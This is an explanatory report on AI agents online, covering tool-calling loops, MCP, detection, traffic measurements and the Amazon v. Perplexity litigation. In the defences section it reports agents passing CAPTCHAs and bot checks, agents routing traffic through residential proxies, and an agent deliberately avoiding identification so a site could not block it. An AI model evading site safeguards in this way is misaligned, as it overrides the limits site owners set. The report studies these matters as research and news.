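# AI agents on the internet: effects on traffic, the economy and governance

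## What an AI agent does online and which rules it meets

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little step-by-step direction. People and companies use agents to search the web, compare products, book travel and write software. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the company or person that runs its software is its operator. When a consumer has ChatGPT book a hotel, the consumer is the principal and OpenAI is the operator. Agents are a type of bot, which is any automated client on the internet. Crawlers are another type, and they collect pages in bulk for search engines, model training or other uses.

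*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments. In the paper's account, a chatbot interacts only with its user, while an agent also interacts directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website. Unlike conventional software, agents can also adapt to incomplete instructions.

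Most of the web predates AI agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), which proposes redesigning the web for agents, points out that the web's builders assumed visitors would be human. They laid out pages for human eyes, and advertisers pay for human attention. An agent doing an ordinary task therefore meets rules that people wrote for other kinds of bots. Website owners and AI companies disagree about how far those rules should apply to agents.

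### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract. A developer lists the available operations, the model picks one and writes a structured request for it, known as a tool call, and separate software carries out the request. The tool often uses an application programming interface (API), the set of requests through which one program uses another's data or functions.

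OpenAI's *Function calling* works through a small case, a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, along with a description of a tool named get_weather and the input it takes, a location.
2. The model replies with a tool call that contains the tool's name and the value "Paris".
3. The application runs the matching code, which returns a temperature of 25 degrees.
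4. The application sends the model the whole exchange so far, including that result.
5. The model writes an answer for the user or makes another tool call, in which case steps 3 to 5 repeat.

An agent is this loop repeated for many rounds, with each result shaping the next choice. The loop normally ends when the model gives a final answer. For some tools, the AI company runs the code. With Anthropic's web search, for instance, one request from a developer can set off several searches on Anthropic's servers before a reply comes back. Whoever runs the code, the model never contacts the outside service directly, so the software that executes the calls is a natural place for a spending limit or a prompt asking the user to confirm a purchase.

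Earlier bots mostly had no such loop. A developer wrote a script for one site and one task, such as reading a price from a fixed spot on a page, and the script failed when the page changed. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sorts bots by how they work. Simple scrapers download a page's raw code. Scripted browsers load the full page and follow a fixed sequence of clicks. Agents follow instructions in ordinary language, and many of them interpret the page visually, so the same program can read a news article and fill in a visa form.

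This generality makes a bot's name less informative. A website owner could once keep a fairly stable list of welcome crawlers, such as Google's, and block most other automated visitors. But an owner who knows which company's agent is visiting still knows little about the visit's purpose, because the principal sets the task. In *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, the internet company Cloudflare therefore separates bots that their operators control directly from those that end users can control, and puts ChatGPT's agent in the second group.

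### Three routes to a service

An agent can reach an online service through an interface the service publishes for programs, through a browser on the operator's computers, or through a browser on the user's own machine. The route largely determines what the service can learn about its visitor.

An agent can use an online service through its published interface, or API. Every API is different, and for a long time developers had to write separate code to connect to each one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. A company sets up an MCP server that lists its tools, and any compatible agent can call them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. Anthropic's directory for the Claude assistant lists over 950 servers.

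According to the announcement of the protocol's latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each of these requests contains the type of operation, the name of the tool, the inputs, and the name and version of the calling software. The caller can put anything it chooses in the name and version. If a task takes several calls, the server can issue a reference number, such as one for a shopping basket, which the model sends back each time. A server can also pause to send the user a question, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the agent's software then repeats the original call with the answer attached.

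The protocol relies on OAuth for access to private accounts. OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program limited access without sharing a password. This grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent is called delegation. The service can then identify the account and the requested operation, and it offers only the operations it has published. It receives no mouse movements or screen size, and it may have no evidence of which model wrote the call.

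Related protocols, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), connect agents to one another. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post from the IETF, one of the internet's main standards bodies, uses a restaurant booking as an example. The diner's agent negotiates a time and a table with the booking company's agent. Someone has to decide how much the company's agent may learn about the diner and how the diner approves a payment.

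**A browser on the operator's computers.** Many services publish no suitable interface, so an agent loads the same pages as a person. When the browser runs in a data centre, the site receives the data centre's IP address instead of the user's. Some operators also label the traffic. Google identifies agents on its own computers as Google-Agent and publishes the IP addresses they use. The software developer Simon Willison found in August 2025 that ChatGPT's agent identified its browser as ordinary Chrome but attached a cryptographic signature that could be traced to ChatGPT. OpenAI's current cloud browser also signs its requests, using a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

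A visitor's IP address does not reliably show whether it is an AI agent. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent always arrived from a single company's network. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, came from about 35 networks each, because both use residential proxies, services that relay traffic through household connections. Most of those addresses did not look like data-centre addresses to the sites the agents visited.

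Some agents run in a browser on the user's machine, either as an extension, such as Claude for Chrome, or as a whole browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. The site receives the user's own IP address and a common browser name, and if the user has already signed in, the agent can work inside that account. The site therefore has to identify the agent by its behaviour. A server can log the IP address, timing and technical settings of each request, while scripts in the page record clicks, typing and scrolling, as the measurement system in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does.

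AI agents can be identified by their behaviour, at least in the laboratory. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Several agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and those that typed were far faster and more even than any student. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly. One trained only on browser characteristics did noticeably worse, since some agents shared identical settings. Cloudflare's bot detection detected one of the seven agents. The classifier's near-perfect score was for agents it had been trained on, on a single site, and a developer could make an agent type more slowly. A site may therefore be able to recognise a local agent, but few site owners should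 assume that theirs currently does.

### Booking a train ticket by hand and by agent

Suppose a traveller wants a ticket from Lyon to Paris on Friday morning. Booking it by hand means opening the railway's site, searching, picking a train, signing in, paying and receiving the confirmation. An agent in a browser goes through the same pages. An agent with access to an MCP server skips the pages and calls the railway's tools. The counts below are illustrative and assume that the browser fetches 40 supporting files, such as images and scripts, for each page.

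| Step | Traveller in a browser | Agent in a browser | Agent through an MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find trains | 2 pages | 2 pages | 1 call (search) |
| Choose a ticket | 1 page | 1 page | 2 calls (create basket, add ticket) |
| Sign in | 1 page | 1 page | None; each call carries proof of the traveller's permission |
| Pay | 1 page | 1 page | 2 calls (pay; pay again with the traveller's approval) |
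| Receive the ticket | 1 page | 1 page | None; it comes with the last reply |
| Supporting files | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| **Total requests to the railway** | **246** | **246** | **5** |
| Requests to the model's provider | 0 | 15 | 5 |

The last row shows the agent's requests to its model, which never reach the railway. In a browser, the agent sends one after nearly every click, while through the MCP server it sends five in total, four to write a call each and one to report back.

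For the same errand, a browser agent puts about as much load on the railway's systems as a customer does, and an MCP agent puts on far less. But people may ask for more when an agent does the searching. If a traveller wants the cheapest morning train in a whole week, the agent runs seven searches instead of one, which raises the MCP total from 5 to 11 and doubles the browser total to 492. A person could run all seven searches too, but many would give up before finishing.

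### Which rules request and which enforce

Some rules for automated clients work only if the client cooperates. The most basic relies on the user-agent string, a line of text in which the client identifies itself. For example, the bot that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question uses the name ChatGPT-User. A server can block any name, but a client can get around the block by sending a false one.

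Robots.txt also rests on cooperation. It is a file that lists which automated clients may fetch which pages of a website. Each entry names a bot and the paths it should not fetch. The webmaster Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, and it became a formal proposed standard only in 2022. Under that standard, *RFC 9309*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". Owners who want to control access to a page need a proper security measure.

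AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to a program that fetches a page because a person asked for it. The standard covers "automatic clients known as crawlers", and it is debatable whether that includes such programs. OpenAI states that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the visit, and Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that its bots honour it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots. TollBit found that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly disallowed it. TollBit counts every such visit as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy.

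Terms of service are a contract, and they don't block an agent during a visit. A company can enforce them afterwards by closing an account or going to court.

Other barriers block requests as they arrive. A rate limit caps how many requests one address or account may make in a given period, and the server rejects the rest. This works well against a single heavy user but is less effective against an operator that spreads requests over many addresses. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A login requirement restricts pages to those with valid credentials.

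In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested such defences by sending twelve tools, six of them agents, to sites that used different ones. Robots.txt stopped only one tool, a scraper that obeys the file by default. A CAPTCHA from Prosopo stopped every scraper and scripted browser, but three agents got through: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT's agent. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks the browser in the background, stopped ChatGPT's agent but not the other two. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models are unlikely to do worse. Anthropic promises that its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs, but the promise appears in its guidance on crawlers and page fetchers, which differ from an extension in a customer's browser.

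Logins are more effective, but they only separate account holders from strangers. An agent that works for an account holder already has the credentials, so a login alone does not show whether a person or a program is using the account.

### The bodies behind the rules

No single authority sets these rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt, and adoption is voluntary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for web pages and browsers, and hosts a community group on agents. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and the top level of network addressing, but does not control who may visit a site. Content delivery networks (CDNs) are companies that run servers between websites and their visitors, so they can measure traffic, block it or charge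 for it. The largest, Cloudflare, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026. Courts decide whether an operator or user broke a contract or a computer misuse law, and what they owe, usually long after the visit.

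## How much internet traffic comes from agents

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people on the web. Bots were making 57.5% of the requests for web pages on the company's network. But few of those bots appear to be AI agents. In the most direct recent measurement, from November 2026, agents were about 0.2% of visitors to websites. That is probably an undercount, and the number is growing quickly. Even so, agents would have to be many times more common than anyone has measured to make up a large part of bot traffic.

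### What Cloudflare counted

The 57.5% is a share of requests for HTML, the code of a web page. Cloudflare's *Glossary* explains that the company's public chart leaves out API calls, images, scripts and fonts by default to represent traditional web traffic. The chart doesn't measure how much data moved or how long anyone stayed. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* points out that people are still the main users of the internet by time spent. Prince could not give an exact date for the crossover and called the data "a bit messy".

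People still generate most traffic if every request is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts bots at 35.5% of all requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. People probably lead on this measure because their browsers fetch dozens of supporting files with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the page.

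Bots had also been ahead before June 2026. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, and people made about 43%. By early December, people's share had risen to 47% and that of non-AI bots had fallen to 44%, but AI bots and Google's crawler made most of the remaining requests, so bots as a whole still had a majority. On these figures, people's share in June 2026 was about the same as in January 2025. The earlier majority was easy to miss because Cloudflare's public chart covered all types of content in 2025.

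Companies differ on when bot traffic overtook human traffic. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French security firm, dates the crossover to 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026. Thales measures traffic to the applications it defends, where bots tend to concentrate.

All of these figures depend on how a company tells bots from people. Cloudflare gives each request a score from 1 to 99 and counts anything below 30 as a bot. A single clue can be enough to decide the score. Cloudflare's *Bot signals* gives the example of a program that claims to be a certain browser but sends its headers, the lines of technical information that accompany a request, in a different order from that browser. That program gets a score of 1. Cloudflare also looks at how a program sets up its encrypted connection, and keeps a list of known bots such as search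 crawlers.

A change in the rules for classifying bots can look like a change in traffic. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points, and it rose in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare probably changed what it classifies as automated, since bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to change their behaviour on the same day.

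### What share agents have

Some journalists, including Wheatley (2026) in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, took "bots" to mean AI agents. Cloudflare encouraged this reading in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), which announced that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold because more than half of traffic was now non-human.

Cloudflare's breakdown of crawler traffic doesn't support calling it "agent" traffic. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training. Over 36% came from mixed-use crawlers, such as Google's, which collect pages for several purposes. Less than 12% were for everything else, including pages that an AI company fetches because a user asked for something. These "user action" requests made up 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter, according to TechnologyChecker,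 and many of them were a chatbot looking up a page to answer a question.

Larger figures for "agentic" traffic usually include crawlers. For example, sysdesign-wiki's *Agentic traffic share* puts it at about 10% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in March 2026, but its definition includes bots that collect training data. According to the analytics company 51Degrees, AI bots of every kind made up 13% of web traffic in September 2026 (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*).

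*The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), from HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, separates agents from other AI traffic. It contains the most quoted statistic on the subject, that traffic from AI agents grew 7,851% in 2025. It also reports that in December 2025, 1.7% of AI traffic came from agents, 74% from training crawlers, and 24% from scrapers that fetch current information for AI products.

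The 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic, not of all traffic. Secondary accounts often don't make this clear. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), for example, calls agents "a tiny percentage of the total", which a reader could take to mean the whole internet. If AI bots made 4.2% of page requests, their average on Cloudflare's network in 2025, then agents made about 0.07% of all page requests, or one in 1,400. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two companies have different customers and definitions.

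Growth of 7,851% means that traffic became about 80 times as large, but the total can still be small if it started from almost nothing. The table below applies HUMAN's growth rates for 2025 to a hypothetical starting point of one million requests.

| | Requests in 2024 | Growth | Requests in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 700,000 | 3.1% | 721,700 | 21,700 |
| All bots, including agents | 300,000 | 23.5% | 370,500 | 70,500 |
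| AI agents alone | 10 | 7,851% | 795 | 785 |

In this example, agent traffic grows hundreds of times faster than bot traffic overall, but it accounts for only about 1% of the increase in bot traffic. People add far more requests than agents do.

Agent traffic has grown a lot since then, but unevenly. It fell in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. It rose 14.8% in June and fell in July, according to HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), and HUMAN then measured 27% growth in August. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can run its own browser, fill in forms and buy things. By October, agent traffic on the sites HUMAN protects was about eight times its August level, and Muse sent 59% of it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*.

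Other companies have measured different trends. Akamai, another content delivery network, saw agent traffic decline in late 2025 while AI bot traffic as a whole rose 1.42 times. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN's, reported that AI agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). Each company can measure only its own customers' traffic and defines agents in its own way.

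*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) reports agents' share of all visitors rather than their growth rate. Jason Packer runs an analytics firm that had recently launched a service for detecting bots and agents. Over 30 days ending in late November, the service recorded 9.8 million visitors to its customers' websites. It classified 44% as bots and 0.2% as AI agents browsing for a person. Among visitors not classified as bots, about one in 300 was an agent.

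Packer's sample is only a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. He checked his result against a study by Microsoft Clarity, an analytics tool that runs on millions of sites. The study covered 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, an average of about 23 each, or less than one a day. Agents' share would be about 0.2% if a typical site in the study had 10,000 sessions a month, and about 0.05% if it had 50,000. Clarity didn't publish the sites' total traffic, and its data ended the day after Muse launched, so the study only weakly supports Packer's number. But it makes a share of 5% or 10% hard to believe for that period.

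### Errors in both directions

The 0.2% figure may be too low, mainly because agents in a browser on the user's own machine can pass for people. HUMAN Security found that such agentic browsers produced nearly three-quarters of agent traffic in April 2026. In the laboratory test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of seven agents. If Packer's service missed agents at the same rate, their true share would be about 1.4%. Nobody has tested his service in this way, so the calculation only indicates how large the error could be.

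Packer also counts only agents that load pages in a real browser. That leaves out agents that use an MCP server, and chatbots that download a page's text without running its scripts. If more companies offer interfaces for agents, agents could do more business online while their share of page visits stays flat.

Agents can also send more requests than a person would for the same task. In Prince's hypothetical example, a person shopping for a camera checks five retailers, while an agent might check 5,000 sites. Few agents today are likely to check anywhere near that many. Packer's data would already include an agent as a visitor to each site it checks, but a count of visitors doesn't show how many pages each one opens. If agents made up 0.2% of visitors and opened ten times as many pages as everyone else, they would account for about 2% of page requests.

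False detections matter because agents are so rare. Out of 1,000 visitors in Packer's sample, about 440 were bots, 558 were people and 2 were agents. A detector that mistook 1% of the people for agents would report nearly six false agents along with the two real ones. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly flagged 7% to 15% of real traffic, although those systems were looking for bots in general.

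HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from other sources. Attackers use these names because many sites let well-known AI crawlers in. A company that counts AI traffic by name alone will therefore count some ordinary scrapers as AI.

Agents probably made up between 0.2% and a few percent of web visits in late 2026, though the upper end is a guess.

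### The load on websites

Even a small share of visitors can be expensive to serve, depending on which pages they request. A content delivery network keeps copies of popular pages in a cache close to visitors and sends them at once when requested. If a page isn't in the cache, the network has to fetch it from the website's own server, known as the origin, which takes longer and adds to the owner's costs.

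Caches work well for people because people tend to want the same pages. A full cache usually discards the page that has gone longest without a request. A crawler that reads an entire site requests thousands of obscure pages, often only once each. These push popular pages out of the cache, and the next person who requests one of those has to wait for it to come from the site's own server. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, argue that caches need a new design for this reason.

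*Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, by Wildani and Ahmad, describes research for Cloudflare in which one of the company's cache servers could answer a clearly smaller share of requests with AI crawlers than without them. The effect was fairly limited, but even a modest drop can matter a lot to the origin server, which handles the requests the cache can't answer. If a cache goes from answering 95% of requests to 90%, the origin has to handle twice as many.

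The researchers also modelled an agent that searches in rounds, refining its answer each time. Typically, 70% to 100% of the pages it fetched in each round were new. Agents that work like this would benefit little from a cache. Wildani and Ahmad suggest a different rule for discarding cached pages and, in the longer term, a separate cache for AI traffic.

The best-documented damage so far comes from crawlers and scrapers. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, used 50% more bandwidth for images and other media because bots were downloading images in bulk for model training. Crawlers downloaded large files from Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, hundreds of times a day. The Fedora project, which distributes a version of Linux, blocked traffic from several whole countries after scrapers slowed its servers for human users. SourceHut, a site for sharing code, became unstable. All four organisations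 eventually blocked some of the traffic.

These cases are poor evidence of what agents cost today, because a training crawler tries to collect everything, while an agent normally stops when it has finished its task. But agents may be harder to serve cheaply if they request fresh data, such as a seat map or a current price, which a cache can't safely store. TechRadar's *'AI traffic is fundamentally changing how the Internet operates'* reports a finding by Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, that uncacheable AI requests are already straining hosting infrastructure. Fastly also found that AI requests, counting all types of AI bot, grew by about 30% over the first five months of 2026.

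Agents probably also add to the load on the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into an IP address. DNS servers store recent answers, so an agent that opens 50 pages on one site may need only a few lookups, while one that compares 5,000 sites could need thousands. There seem to be no published measurements of how much agents add to DNS traffic.

### The forecast of 1,000 times human traffic

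Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, predicted on an earnings call in August 2026 that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years "if the current trends continue". TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) notes that Seifert admitted he had been wrong before. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had also been wrong when he predicted that bot traffic would not pass human traffic until the end of 2027.

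If current trends continue, bots as a whole would make three to five times as many page requests as people in 2031, far short of 1,000 times as many. In June 2026 they made about 1.35 page requests for each one by a person. To reach 1,000 in five years, that ratio would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year. It grew 1.2-fold in 2025 according to HUMAN's figures, and just under 1.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 according to Cloudflare's figures for all requests.

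The forecast makes more sense as a claim about agents. Packer's data include roughly one agent for every 280 people. For agents alone to outnumber people by 1,000 to one in 2031, that ratio would have to grow about 12-fold each year. HUMAN measured much faster growth than that in 2025, and the eightfold rise from August to October 2026 was faster still. Someone could therefore reach Seifert's number by extending the recent trend for agents.

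There are good reasons, however, to doubt that the trend will last. Agents grew 80-fold in 2025 because there were hardly any in 2024. Much of the rise in autumn 2026 came from Meta offering an agent to its enormous existing audience, which it can do only once. Each page an agent reads also costs money, for the model and for the website's servers. Seifert said that "we've got to get a lot more efficient" if traffic grows as he expects. Websites can also refuse requests. TechnologyChecker found that 37% of crawler requests ended in an error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. Some of those errors were missing pages, but many were blocks.

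Agent traffic could still grow many times over by 2031, and a site that plans its capacity around today's 0.2% share may not have enough. But for agent traffic to reach a thousand times human traffic, it would have to grow for several more years at a pace seen only when it started from a tiny base.

Cloudflare would also profit from the future Seifert describes, since it sells tools for blocking, charging and serving bots. HUMAN, DataDome, Akamai and Fastly sell bot management too. These companies have a reason to publicise their most dramatic figures, such as 7,851% instead of 1.7%, though that doesn't make their counts false. Packer has the same incentive, but he found that agents are rare, which makes his own product look less necessary. That is some reason to trust his finding, despite the small sample.

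### A better measurement

Academic researchers have mostly studied whether websites can recognise agents, and have done little to measure how common they are. To measure this, researchers would need a random sample of websites, including ones that have never bought protection against bots. Operators such as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would report how many visits their agents made to those sites in a given month and how many requests they sent, whether through a browser or an API. Comparing these reports with the sites' own logs would give agents' share of traffic and the proportion of agent traffic that current detectors miss. The records would be easier to match if agents signed their requests.

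Agent operators should be able to count, at least roughly, the pages their agents open, since an agent's model has to receive the contents of each page it acts on. Meta discloses that more than 10 million people have set up Muse and that about a quarter of them use it on any given day, but the number of pages those agents open would be more useful for measuring traffic. Even that count would be a minimum, because it would miss agents that people run on their own computers with open-source software.

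## The view that agents should have the same access as their users

People have always used software to reach websites. A browser requests each page and decides how to display it, a password manager fills in the login, and an ad blocker removes parts the user doesn't want. Supporters of equal access see an AI agent as another such tool. They argue that a site open to a person should also be open to the software that person chooses, unless the site has a good reason to refuse it. This view gives websites the least control over access of the four main views on how the internet should treat agents. A US appeals court partly supported it in August 2026.

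### The case for equal access

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent only exercises the user's right. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. A hospital that refuses to deal with the surrogate is in effect refusing to deal with the patient.

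However, sites already stop customers from delegating to other people. A newspaper, for example, can forbid subscribers to share their passwords with friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend might otherwise have paid, while an agent would never have been a customer, so the newspaper loses no sale. This argument works for subscriptions but is weaker for sites funded by advertising, because when an agent reads a page for someone, that person doesn't see the ads. Pattison and colleagues answer that people are already allowed to use ad blockers, which have the same effect. Even so, they say only that protecting ad revenue "may" turn out to be a bad reason for blocking agents.

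Agents could save consumers time and give them help that mostly wealthy people can afford now, such as a broker or a personal assistant. An agent might compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or cancel a subscription. Much of this work takes place on the sites of companies that would rather customers didn't do it. If those companies can block agents, people won't be able to use them where they are most useful.

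Agents may also increase competition. An agent that works on every shop's site makes it easier to switch shops, and the shops don't have to cooperate. A dominant platform has a reason to prevent this, especially if it has its own agent. The lawyer Zefang Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Perplexity has argued in court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

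US competition law gives this argument little support. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid their competitors. Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to rely on that ruling, and they consider consumer protection law more promising. A site that advertises full access but quietly gives its customers' agents worse access may be deceiving those customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against deception.

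Equal access also might not spread power more widely. By October 2026, Meta's Muse was sending more than half of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security measured, so shoppers who use agents to avoid Amazon's defaults may get Meta's instead.

Some disabled people can only practically use a website through other software. The best-known example is the screen reader, which reads pages aloud for blind users, and Pattison and colleagues note that the law has long protected screen readers. An agent could do more, such as filling in a long form for someone who can't easily type. A site could ban agents and exempt disabled users, but it would have to ask visitors about their health. This is a good argument against blanket bans, but it helps less in deciding what limits a site may set for everyone's agents.

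### Two proposals for new rules

Pattison and colleagues would balance delegation with duties for both platforms and agents. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they admit, what they block and why. Agents would have to identify themselves and whoever they act for, using extensions of existing login standards such as OAuth. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent could show that someone had authorised it without naming them.

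A site could still restrict agents, but only in proportion to a concrete risk. The restriction would have to advance its stated aim, be the mildest measure that achieves it, and do no more harm than good. Evidence of risk could come from real incidents or from safety tests that show a credible way for harm to occur. Good reasons would include server load, fraud and other people's privacy, but not protecting a competitive position. In exceptional cases, a site could also keep agents out of a space meant for humans, such as a support group.

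Suppose a railway bans all agents because touts use them to buy up holiday tickets. The ban would probably reduce touting, but a limit of four tickets per account might work just as well while still letting ordinary travellers use agents. In that case the ban would be excessive. If the touts opened thousands of accounts to get around the limit, the railway would have a better case for a stricter rule. Someone would have to settle such disputes, and at present the railway decides for itself. Pattison and colleagues think legislators are most likely to start with the disclosure rules.

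Bandara and colleagues also want agents to have the same presumption of access as the people they represent. Under their proposal, each request would carry standard headers declaring the agent's identity, the person it represents and what it intends to do. A new file, agents.txt, would replace robots.txt and let a site set different rules for different purposes. Sites would limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them, and could offer a separate version of each page for agents.

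The headers would work like a browser's user-agent string, so a site would rely on what the agent declares about itself. That makes the system easy to adopt, since nobody has to issue credentials, but a scraper could send the same headers. Training crawlers send far more traffic than agents do, so a rule that let crawlers pass as agents could be expensive for websites. With only declarations to go on, sites would have to rely mainly on rate limits to contain crawler traffic. Verified credentials would let a site refuse a crawler that isn't acting for a user, but someone would have to issue and check them.

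### Amazon v. Perplexity

Neither proposal is law. The main legal test of equal access so far is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its Comet browser, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity released Comet in 2025 and chose not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon detect and block the Assistant.

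Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity argued in a public reply, reposted by Sneos (2025), that an AI assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and visits a site with its user's credentials, permissions and rights.

In March 2026 a federal district judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. She had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission and without Amazon's. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges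 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On 4 August a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

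The suit continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a lot, because the August ruling depends on what Perplexity's servers do.

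### The browser design behind the ruling

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
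4. The browser carries out the instruction, and any new request to Amazon comes from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers therefore exchange messages with the user's computer but never contact Amazon. The panel turned to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for the clearest account of this. EFF, a digital rights group, filed the brief jointly with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

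To win under the CFAA, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from it, causing a loss of at least $5,000. The panel considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer in this way, which means a person or a company. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it could not itself have accessed Amazon's computers. Either the customer or Perplexity was using it to do so.

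The panel used the definition of access from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder. On that definition, the customer enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but the panel held that this alone is not entry. Similarly, someone who gives directions by phone to a friend inside a building has not entered it.

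Amazon argued that the Assistant acts on its own and that Perplexity's servers direct it, so Perplexity should be responsible for the Assistant's actions. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their friends inside Facebook, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable because it needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. Chesney had applied the same reasoning to Perplexity.

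The panel found that *Power Ventures* did not settle the matter. The earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly discussed whether it was authorised to. But the panel did not overrule that decision, so if a court finds that an agent's operator did access a site, the site's refusal could still outweigh the user's permission.

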